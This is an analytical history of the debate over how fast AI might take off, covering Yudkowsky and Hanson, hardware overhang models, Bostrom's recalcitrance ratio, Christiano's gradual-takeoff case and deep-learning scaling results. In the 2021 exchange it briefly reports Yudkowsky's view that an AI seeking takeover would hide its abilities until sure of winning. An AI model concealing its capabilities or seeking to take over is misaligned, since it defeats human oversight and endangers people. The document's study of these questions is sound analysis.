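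Yudkowsky also applied the demand to Hanson's own work. Hanson had written an economic model of machine intelligence in which computers supply ever cheaper workers, but the workers never think faster than people. Hanson defended this as standard practice, since simple growth models combine the number of workers and their speed of thought into a single quantity of labor. Yudkowsky answered that a hundred times as many researchers is not the same as researchers with a hundred times as long to work. He was surely right, because many discoveries can't be made until earlier ones have been. Hanson's rule is a good reason to be less confident in an untested theory, but it doesn't show that a tested theory still applies when its assumptions no longer hold.

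Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much growth the scenario required. Hanson estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-conquering in a week would have to gain more than twenty orders of magnitude in capability, which he put at sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to its critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), and further gains after that. He also said his core argument didn't require the takeoff to happen in a week, and that one lasting two years would do. That removes much of their disagreement about speed, since Hanson himself expected a transition of several years.

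Hanson's most general objection was to the mathematics. Anyone can pick two things that speed each other up, leave out everything else, and get growth that runs to infinity. In real economies, dozens of factors develop together, with many such loops and many things holding them back, yet "usually it all adds up to exponential growth". In the equation, this means *k* stays close to 1 for long periods without anybody tuning it. Yudkowsky's explanation was that human brains had stayed the same throughout, so the strongest loop had never closed. Both accounts fit the history of a world in which only humans did research, which was the only history the debaters could test them on.

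## Spare computing power and models of takeoff, 2010 to 2014

Vinge had suggested in 1993 that hardware might surpass the brain some years before anybody got the software to work. In October 2010 Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, turned that remark into an argument about timing. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, starts from a forecast drawn from Moravec, Vinge and others that computers more powerful than the brain will be cheap within several decades, that software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

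Critics usually attacked the middle step, since having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing what to run on it. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the pair's conference talk, largely agreed with the critics. Faster hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and large datasets, but better software had often produced bigger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence hadn't grown nearly as much. Perhaps progress in AI depended on a chain of rare inventions, each of which needed the one before. In that case 10,000 people working for one year would probably make less progress than 1,000 people working for ten.

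### Late and sharp

If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving until someone finds the missing idea. Suppose that in year 0 a project's budget buys a computer that does 10^14 FLOP per second, just enough to run one human-level mind at human speed, and that the computing power this budget buys doubles every two years. The project can run one copy if the idea comes in year 0, but if it comes in year 20, after ten doublings, the same budget runs 1,024 copies.

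Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be relatively soft. The first AI would already be using about as much computing power as its makers could afford, so at the start it could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. A late takeoff would be sharp because the computers would already exist. He wrote that it looked hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. If his argument is right, slow progress in AI is less reassuring than some people find it, because a longer delay would make the eventual takeoff sharper.

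He had little to offer as a remedy. Researchers could try to solve the software problem sooner, but if that were easy, somebody would have done it. Governments could slow down Moore's law, but nobody would want that. Or people could try to achieve brain emulation first, by scanning a brain and simulating it, because that seemed to depend more on hardware. But slow progress in neuroscience might delay emulation too, and the same surplus of hardware would build up in the meantime.

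The argument works whether the missing software is one idea or many, but it requires the software to be nearly useless until it is complete. If incomplete versions were worth running, companies would already have run them on the spare computers, and AI would have improved in public as the hardware improved.

The premise is also in some tension with the conclusion. If AI research is so sequential that ten times as many people barely speed it up, then 1,024 copies of a human-level researcher shouldn't make it anywhere near 1,024 times faster. A faster mind would help more than extra copies. Salamon (2011) emphasized speed in a paper abstract, arguing that if AI is limited by software, then by the time the software exists there may be hardware to run it "at far more than human speeds". In *Why we need friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined AIs both spreading across cheap hardware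 until they outnumbered people and thinking thousands or millions of times faster than people do.

At one doubling every two years, a millionfold increase takes forty years. Extra hardware makes a single mind faster only if its work can be split among many processors. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that the speed of individual processors had almost stopped rising in 2004. Most of the later growth in computing power therefore came from adding processors, which is better suited to running many copies of a mind than to running one mind very fast.

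### What if the mind is expensive to make?

The calculation above includes only the computing power needed to run a mind, on the assumption that creating one takes little more. It fails if the AI has to acquire its abilities in a huge training run. With the earlier figures of 10^25 FLOP for training and 100 days to finish, the project needs a computer about 11,600 times as powerful as the one that runs a single copy, which it can't afford until year 27.

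| Year the idea comes | Copies at once, if making the mind is nearly free | Year training becomes affordable, or the idea's year if later | Copies at once after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27 | 11,600 |
| 10 | 32 | 27 | 11,600 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 27 | 11,600 |
| 30 | 33,000 | 30 | 33,000 |
| 40 | 1,050,000 | 40 | 1,050,000 |

If training takes a lot of computing power, an idea that comes in year 20 is no more explosive than one that comes in year 0, because the AI arrives in year 27 either way. A later idea is more explosive only if it comes after year 27.

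This change hurts the small team most. A team with a hundredth of the budget can still run ten copies in year 20 if creating the AI takes almost no computation, but if training takes 10^25 FLOP, it has to wait until about year 40, thirteen years after the richer project gets its AI.

But the large amount of computing power needed for training also undermines the idea that an early takeoff would be soft. A project with barely enough computing power to train its AI can run 11,600 copies of it the day after training ends. It can't train a bigger one, and even a second run of the same size would occupy every machine for another 100 days, leaving none to run the copies. The pace of takeoff would therefore depend on how much the copies could improve the software without a large new training run.

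Yudkowsky discussed a closely related problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Friends had objected that the first advanced AI might already be using much of the world's computing power, which would make it slow and hard to speed up. He couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms. He also noted that an AI with poor algorithms and vast hardware would gain even more from better algorithms. Both the objection and his answer concern the computing power needed to run the AI, and neither addresses an AI that needs little computing power to run but an enormous amount to create.

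### Returns on reinvested thinking

In that 2013 paper, Yudkowsky mainly wanted to restate the takeoff question as one about investment. He asked how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to make itself a better thinker. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and sketched three outcomes, using the multiplication factor from Fermi's reactor as a loose guide.

If the return is well below one, the process dies out. Engineers might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that its work wasn't worth the electricity, because the easy discoveries had already been made. If the return is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, roughly as Hanson expected. If it is far above one and each round is short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

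The length of a round matters a great deal. An investment that pays back a hundredfold in a year sounds better than one that grows by a tenth of a percent an hour. But the second, reinvested every hour, grows more than six-thousandfold in the year. This is why Yudkowsky no longer thought Moore's law would play much of a part: waiting for new chips takes too long. (In 2026 Forethought still described the time taken by one trip around the loop as a neglected parameter.)

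His evidence on the size of the return came from several fields, and he warned against expecting them all to follow one law. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in rating, which suggests diminishing returns, but programmers also improved the programs. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. The later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor with about a fifth as many operations per second. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should take about 95 percent of the available game points. In chipmaking, Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the power of its processors doubled faster than the spending did.

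He also made a new argument based on the brain, which uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 percent. If more thinking were of little further use, or extra neurons added little thinking, natural selection should favor a smaller brain that uses less energy. But the brain grew over the course of human evolution, so better brain design seems to have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. If AI behaves in the same way, spare hardware could run copies and also push a design that had fallen short past the threshold, as extra uranium does in a reactor, though Yudkowsky saw very little way to estimate the odds of that.

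In 2008 a reader had objected that human intelligence might have risen quickly because selection for it was unusually strong. The new paper responds with population genetics. A mutation that makes its bearer 3 percent fitter has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. If improvements to the brain had become a hundred times less valuable, brain evolution would nearly have stopped, because each improvement would have had a 0.06 percent chance of spreading and would have needed 87,500 generations, or roughly two million years, to do so.

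This reply is good but limited, because the formula measures how much a mutation helped an animal reproduce, which may differ from how much smarter it made the animal. If our ancestors competed mainly by outwitting one another, or chose their mates for cleverness, a tiny gain in intelligence could have given them a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky acknowledged that runaway sexual selection would have this effect, and said it should lower the estimate to some extent.

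He roughly ranked better-designed minds first, bigger or faster minds second, and more minds last. He judged that the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were vastly more scientists. He also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than fifty thousand people over the Internet. According to a later note in the paper, Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example.

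That ranking makes a hardware overhang less valuable if the spare hardware would mostly run copies. Yudkowsky thought AIs might cooperate much better than people, since they could copy skills directly instead of explaining them, and he blamed much of the poor scaling of science on its institutions. But he also suggested that important discoveries may have to come one after another, in which case AIs would do no better.

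The paper makes no forecast from any of this. It proposes that each side write down its growth curves and state which ones history has ruled out, and it predicts that even a successful model would answer only a few crude questions. He had moved towards thinking that a takeoff spread across many projects was at least conceivable, partly because chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code.

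### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives the central formula:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. If effort rises tenfold while recalcitrance doubles, progress becomes five times as fast. The formula is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from claims about the two quantities. It can be related to the 2008 equation *dy/dt = c·y^k*. If effort is proportional to the AI's capability, constant recalcitrance gives *k* = 1 and exponential growth, while recalcitrance that rises in proportion to capability gives linear growth.

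Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level, and three of his reasons bear on the key-insight view. A single last insight might turn up when everything else was ready. There might be a hardware overhang, in which case a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. There might also be a content overhang, because civilization has already written down most of what it knows, and an AI that could read with understanding, at machine speed, might absorb it very quickly. Someone who agrees that intelligence needs a mass of particular knowledge could therefore still expect a sudden takeoff, since the AI would only have to read what people took centuries to gather.

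A comment under Grace's guide asked why anybody would have a human-level AI that could read extremely fast but hadn't already read most of the Internet on its way to the human level. Similarly, if more machines are cheap and useful, developers will have bought them before the AI reached human level. Someone replied that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so the ability would arrive in one jump. This is possible, but then the sudden progress would come from the jump in ability rather than from the overhang. An overhang is also a one-off gain, and a project that has used it up needs another source of growth.

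Bostrom's argument relied on an increase in optimization power, the effort put into improving the AI. Success would attract money and talent. Later, at a point he called the crossover, the AI would start doing most of the work of improving itself, and each improvement would help it make the next. He thought the transition to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, but he didn't rule out decades.

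Grace was unconvinced, and used Google to show how far an ordinary organization is from the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. A system past the crossover would have to supply most of its own inputs. Extra money also doesn't reliably produce extra progress. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, yet a quick look at several measures of the technology showed surprisingly little effect. One example isn't conclusive, but Bostrom's argument needed some estimate of how much the effort would grow and how much was required.

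### Diminishing returns

The most common objection in these years was that software improvements run out. For any task on a given machine, some program is the most efficient possible. If the current program is a quarter as efficient, engineers can double its efficiency only twice. The philosopher David Chalmers, who was sympathetic to the intelligence explosion, thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2025) later developed the complaint that supporters of the hypothesis had given too little reason to expect such growth to continue.

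The important question is how high the limit is, since nobody disputed that growth must stop somewhere. Between about 1970 and 2001, compiler research made typical programs run only three to eight times faster, a tiny gain beside the progress in hardware. But a compiler has to keep the programmer's method. Software gains reached roughly a thousandfold in simulations of electrically conducting fluids, where researchers could replace the method itself. An AI that could only tidy up its code would face the same restriction as a compiler. One that could invent new methods of learning might have ten doublings ahead of it, or thirty, and nobody in 2014 knew how to determine the number.

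Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, tried to quantify the problem that year. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself, so no intelligence explosion would occur.

The figure comes from the square root of 2, about 1.4, which is 70 percent of 2. But this assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can only design an AI of 1, when in the example it has just designed an AI of 2. Correcting this gives the AI's successor an intelligence of 2.8, and the next ones 3.4 and 3.7, approaching a limit of 4. That limit exists only because each designer gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch. If every AI can build on the work already done, and works at a rate proportional to its intelligence, the same square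 law gives linear growth with no limit.

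## What deep learning did to both positions, 2012 to 2023

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson had no general learning system to argue about. Yudkowsky expected that building a capable mind would depend mostly on a few deep insights into its design. Hanson thought a capable mind needed an enormous store of content, which many people would have to build up through thousands of small improvements. Most of the evidence after 2012 came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and neither of them had predicted its success.

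### An old idea on two graphics cards

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. For 15.3 percent of the test photographs, the right answer was not among AlexNet's five best guesses. The runner-up's error rate by the same measure was 26.2 percent.

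Researchers had been using the ideas behind AlexNet since the 1980s. They had trained neural networks by backpropagation and used convolution, which looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. But they had lacked 1.2 million labeled photographs and chips fast enough to learn from them. Krizhevsky wrote code to train AlexNet on two video-game graphics cards, and the training took between five and six days. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, puts the total training computation at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

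AlexNet is the closest match in this period to the early story of a few clever people with ordinary machines. But in that story the idea arrives after the hardware, whereas the idea behind AlexNet came decades before the hardware and the data. Its three developers also didn't keep their lead, because they published the method and within two years nearly every serious entry in the contest used it.

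Researchers then found that similar networks kept improving on bigger machines. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in leading training runs doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. Between AlexNet and late 2017 it grew 300,000-fold; at the old pace, it would have grown about sixfold. Better chips explain part of this growth, but most of it came because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and their employers were willing to pay for them.

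### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, had started by studying human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of eighteen world titles.

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program with one neural network, which takes the stones on the board as input and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before each move, so it chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the eventual winner. The adjusted network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle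 repeats. Earlier versions had also used a second network, some hand-designed descriptions of the board, and quick random games to judge positions, all of which DeepMind removed.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After forty days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

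In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program's success as evidence for his side. People had spent centuries accumulating knowledge of Go, and DeepMind had discarded all of it and ended up with a better player. He argued that the supposed need for human content had not prevented rapid gains in this case. He also pointed out that Go programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far beyond them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. He added that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

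Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero uses four TPUs, Google's custom AI chips. The finished program needs that many to play, but training took far more. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates from the number and length of the practice games that training used 6,380 TPUs for three days, which would have cost about $3 million to rent in 2018. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the cost of the computation, including preliminary runs, at roughly $10 million.

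AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover magazine. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The result shows that a program can learn Go without human experience if it can generate enough of its own, which takes a lot of compute.

Dropping the human games also probably did not cause most of the improvement. On the rating scale that Silver and Hassabis use, the version that beat Lee scores about 3,700, Master about 4,800, and AlphaGo Zero a little over 5,000. Master started from human games and still achieved most of the gain. This still favors Yudkowsky's emphasis on design, but it weakens his argument that human knowledge was holding the program back.

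Hanson replied that he had never doubted simple tools could do very well at narrow tasks. Programmers have had superhuman methods for sorting lists for decades. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of AGI. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more good tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one anybody would need. He agreed that nobody could easily prove either view wrong. One reader objected that Hanson was treating the result as almost no evidence, even though a single simple method had just replaced a more complicated system.

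Hanson was right that Go is a special case. Its rules are exact, so a computer can generate unlimited practice games and score each one perfectly. Nobody can do that for medicine or running a company. Yudkowsky's other point was that a single laboratory had pulled ahead of everyone else, but that lead didn't last long. Facebook released its own open version of the program in May 2018, seven months later.

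### Short programs and enormous training runs

The systems that came closest to general ability learned from human writing. In June 2017 researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a neural network that calculates which other words in a passage matter most for interpreting each word. The experiment used little computing power. OpenAI estimates it at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which AlexNet's two graphics cards could have done in twelve weeks.

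OpenAI's GPT models are transformers that learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. During training, the computer compares each prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. The loss is the average size of the errors.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the loss fell in a regular way as the models, the amount of text and the compute increased. When the other two weren't holding it back, the loss *L* depended on training compute *C* approximately as

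*L ∝ C^(−0.05)*

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The returns diminished steeply but predictably, so a company could estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. The network's shape, such as its number of layers, made little difference over a wide range.

In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, concluded from training more than 400 models that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The team found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and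 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training each took roughly the same compute, but Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent of the questions on a broad academic test correctly, and Gopher 60 percent.

The Chinchilla result is an example of an insight that takes one sentence to state and improves results on the same hardware. But the team had to train hundreds of models to find it, which a small group with a few computers couldn't have done. The improvement also came from training on more human writing.

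GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. Derek Jones cites this figure in the blog *The Shape of Code* and compares it to a few days on one of the world's eight fastest supercomputers. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute for GPT-4, released in 2023, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long AlexNet's two cards would have needed to do the same training at the speed they achieved in 2012.

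| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on AlexNet's two cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 5.5 days |
| First transformer | 2017 | 8 × 10^18 | 12 weeks |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 4,500 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 9,500 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 600,000 years |

An ordinary desktop of 2008 was slower still. At a generous 10^11 FLOP per second, it would take about 100,000 years to train GPT-3. It could run the trained model at about 3.5 seconds per token if it had enough memory, but the parameters take up 350 gigabytes and a typical desktop had only a few.

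These figures support only part of the key-insight view. Yudkowsky's side of the debate did better on the design, since the architecture was simple enough for Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, to write a teaching version of GPT in about 300 lines of code. Hanson's side did better on content and compute. A transformer with random parameters produces gibberish. Its abilities come from what it learns, and that learning took a large share of the text on the Internet and more computing power than any small team could afford.

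Hanson's picture also needs correcting, because one company could copy existing text and have a simple program learn from it in a few months, without organizing the content by hand or building a separate tool for each subject. This is fairly close to Bostrom's content overhang, except that the models learned from the text while they were becoming capable, as Grace's commenter had expected, rather than afterward.

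### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

By the late 2010s Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had become the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) predicts that world economic output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still be much faster than any economic growth in history, but people would have several years to notice it.

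The argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already speed up research, make a lot of money and be useful to armies. By the time the incredible one arrives, the world will have changed greatly, and its owner's rivals will have strong AIs too. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, since an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it.

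Economic history mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one apparent exception between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that long ago are very rough, so these exceptions are weak evidence against the pattern. But all of this evidence comes from economies in which humans did all the thinking, and Yudkowsky had objected to such evidence since 2008.

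Christiano also answered the argument from chimpanzees and humans. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a few simple changes might have improved that skill enormously. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a long summary of the dispute, compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to hire any salespeople, then sees sales leap when it finally does. AI companies are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should leave fewer easy improvements unmade. This is a good reply as long as developers know what to try, but it doesn't help much if the important improvement is an idea that nobody has had. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

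### How often technology jumps

If large jumps are common in other technologies, a jump in AI should surprise us less. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace helped found, spent several years looking for such jumps. Its researchers measured each one by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, it delivered at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends. Ten events, including the atomic bomb and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, clearly delivered more than a century of progress, and another five clearly delivered between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) counts 53 events in all that were smaller or less certain than the top ten.

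Very large jumps do happen, but technology doesn't usually advance that way. The survey probably makes them look more common than they are, because the researchers mostly examined cases already suggested as likely jumps. A jump on one measure also doesn't necessarily change the world, as with the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which failed within weeks.

In a 2021 discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, started with a chance of about 5 percent that a new technology would have a sudden, very large effect, and saw nothing about AI that should move him far from it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought this was the wrong starting point because general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in humans, and little could be learned about it from steam engines and telescopes. Shah answered that this would matter if AGI worked on a new principle,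 as nuclear weapons did, but he didn't see why it couldn't just be ordinary AI on a larger scale. By then GPT-3 had made Shah's position easier to defend than it would have been in 2008.

### Yudkowsky answers Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this on a chat server in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that some weaker system will always come first, but denied that it must come years earlier or have a noticeable effect. He gave three examples. Chicago had an almost-working nuclear reactor an hour before it had a working one. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery of humans but nothing like 10 percent of their effect on the world. And nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as much business.

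He also gave reasons why the warning might not appear in economic statistics. Regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if the trials and approvals take most of a year. And an AI that wanted to take over would have good reason to hide its abilities until it was sure of winning. He expected ordinary economic growth to continue until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

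Christiano's main answer was that if investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, somebody will already have tried most of the intermediate steps. In his view, AlphaGo broke the trend in Go because few people had been working seriously on Go programs. Similarly, the Wright brothers' first airplane was a breakthrough in a tiny field, and it needed many improvements before it mattered to the economy. Yudkowsky replied that a project's core research often can't make good use of more than about fifty people, so more money doesn't guarantee that somebody finds the important idea early.

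Yudkowsky again compared self-improvement to Fermi's reactor, where a tiny change near the threshold makes a very large difference. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* offers a good objection. Programmers were already using Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, and it probably made AI research slightly faster. Better models would presumably do more of the work, like interns in a laboratory whose professor still handles the hardest problems. A sudden takeoff needs a gap in that progression, or improvement so fast that the intermediate stages last only days, and Yudkowsky hadn't given much evidence for either.

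A related dispute concerned what to measure. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, pointed out that the GPT models had roughly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well programs predict text. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had predicted great things from larger models, replied that the trend didn't help predict what the models would be able to do, because nobody could have said in advance which score would bring useful translation or programming. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody would be able to find smooth trend lines underlying even the end of the world. Christiano offered to forecast gradual change in anything Yudkowsky chose, including money earned and jobs done.

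I think both had a point here, and they are compatible: the loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears within a year.

 

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet, because both expected steady progress until shortly before superhuman AI. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky, but it is weak evidence about takeoff, because either gradual improvement or a sudden jump can produce fast progress in mathematics.

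### Scoring the 2008 predictions

In 2023 a member of the forum LessWrong scored the predictions in the debate book that later events had tested. The review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compares how surprised each debater's readers would have been by the fifteen years after the debate.

Yudkowsky clearly won the argument over Cyc, Lenat's hand-typed database. Hanson had thought it promising and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky had said that Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world, since its entries were only labels linked to other labels. Modern language models don't need it. Yudkowsky also did better on brain emulation, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to arrive first than hand-coded AI. The reviewer gave him only a little credit for that, because both men had been very unsure about dates.

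The reviewer credited Hanson with the better predictions about how much AIs could share. Yudkowsky had expected AIs to differ so much in design that they could hardly exchange what they had learned, and that an improvement to one would seldom help another. Both obstacles would help a leading project stay ahead. Hanson had expected designs to converge, as they do in most industries, and they did. Most of the field adopted the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Engineers can also connect a trained vision model to a trained language model, or average the parameters of two related image models and get a sensible mixture.

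Several commenters would have scored this the other way. Averaging works only if the two models shared the early part of their training, and companies usually train each new language model from scratch. One commenter argued that the transformer is the wrong thing to examine, because the program that does the thinking is in the trained parameters, and if one model learns to reason better, the others don't improve. Others replied that hobbyists were already training small models on GPT-4's answers, which passes on some of its skill. Shared methods probably matter most to the question of locality, and Hanson was right about those, since a rival could read about the transformer in a published paper.

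Compute was Hanson's strongest result. He had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which describes AlexNet very well. Yudkowsky had consistently ranked algorithms above hardware. Some commenters defended him with a thought experiment. If somebody had sent *Attention Is All You Need* back to 2008, they argued, researchers would have made fast progress with the machines they had, whereas modern chips without modern ideas would have left them years of work. The reviewer answered that nobody could name an important success of the period that had done without large amounts of compute. (Later measurements try to separate the contributions of ideas, data and compute.)

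The reviewer did not name a winner on the importance of human content. AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky's position, while GPT-4, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing, supported Hanson's. The reviewer also wrote that the leading programs for the video games *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* needed human data to get started. That is true of DeepMind's *StarCraft* program, but OpenAI's *Dota 2* program learned by playing itself, with some help from rules its designers wrote. One commenter would have decided the whole item in Hanson's favor because the most useful systems mainly imitated people.

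It was just as hard to judge who was right about the number of missing insights. Yudkowsky had guessed about ten, with perhaps only one or two of them important, while Hanson had expected thousands of small ones. The reviewer leaned towards Hanson, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in hundreds of small ways. A commenter disagreed, saying that the transformer was one simple idea and most of the later progress came from running it on more hardware. If so, few insights were needed, as Yudkowsky had predicted, but he overestimated how far they would go without more compute.

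Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done slightly better. One commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson a clear advantage on the importance of compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output. None of these points tests the debate's central claim, that an AI improving itself could leave the rest of the world behind in weeks.

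Yudkowsky says he was wrong mainly by being too cautious. In 2017 he wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He later said the same of GPT-3, which had a simpler architecture and generalized more widely than he had argued for in 2008. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a part of the brain devoted to car design, but the reviewer couldn't find that argument in the debate book. Yudkowsky acknowledged that recent results had depended on huge amounts of compute, but blamed the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than any basic fact about computer science. That defense is hard to test until somebody builds a comparable system with much less compute.

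By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format, but he kept his view on the larger question. After Bostrom's book came out in 2014, he published the post *I Still Don't Get Foom*, and in his 2017 reply on AlphaGo Zero he said that his view had always allowed for powerful, simple tools. He also estimated there that, at past rates of progress averaged over all fields, human-level AI might be centuries away. GPT-4 passed professional exams in law and medicine less than six years later.

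## How much progress has come from ideas, data and compute, measured 2024 to 2026

Language models improved after 2012 because researchers had better ideas, trained on more and better text, and used more compute. These changes happened together, so comparing an old model with a new one can't show how much each contributed. Since 2024, several groups have tried to separate the causes, mostly by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one.

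The algorithmic efficiency gain is the compute an older method needs to reach a certain score, divided by the compute a newer method needs. If last year's method needs 10^20 FLOP and this year's needs 2 × 10^19, the gain is fivefold. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 newer networks could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. On AlexNet's two graphics cards, that would have cut training from five and a half days to about three hours.

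A more efficient method multiplies the effect of whatever compute a company already has. If a company buys ten times as many chips and also finds a method five times as efficient, it gets the results its old method would have given on fifty times as many chips.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models and estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods brought a gain of about 22,000-fold, while compute grew about ten-million-fold. Because these factors multiply, it makes sense to compare them in powers of ten. Methods contributed a little over four and compute contributed seven, so methods supplied about 38 percent of the total.

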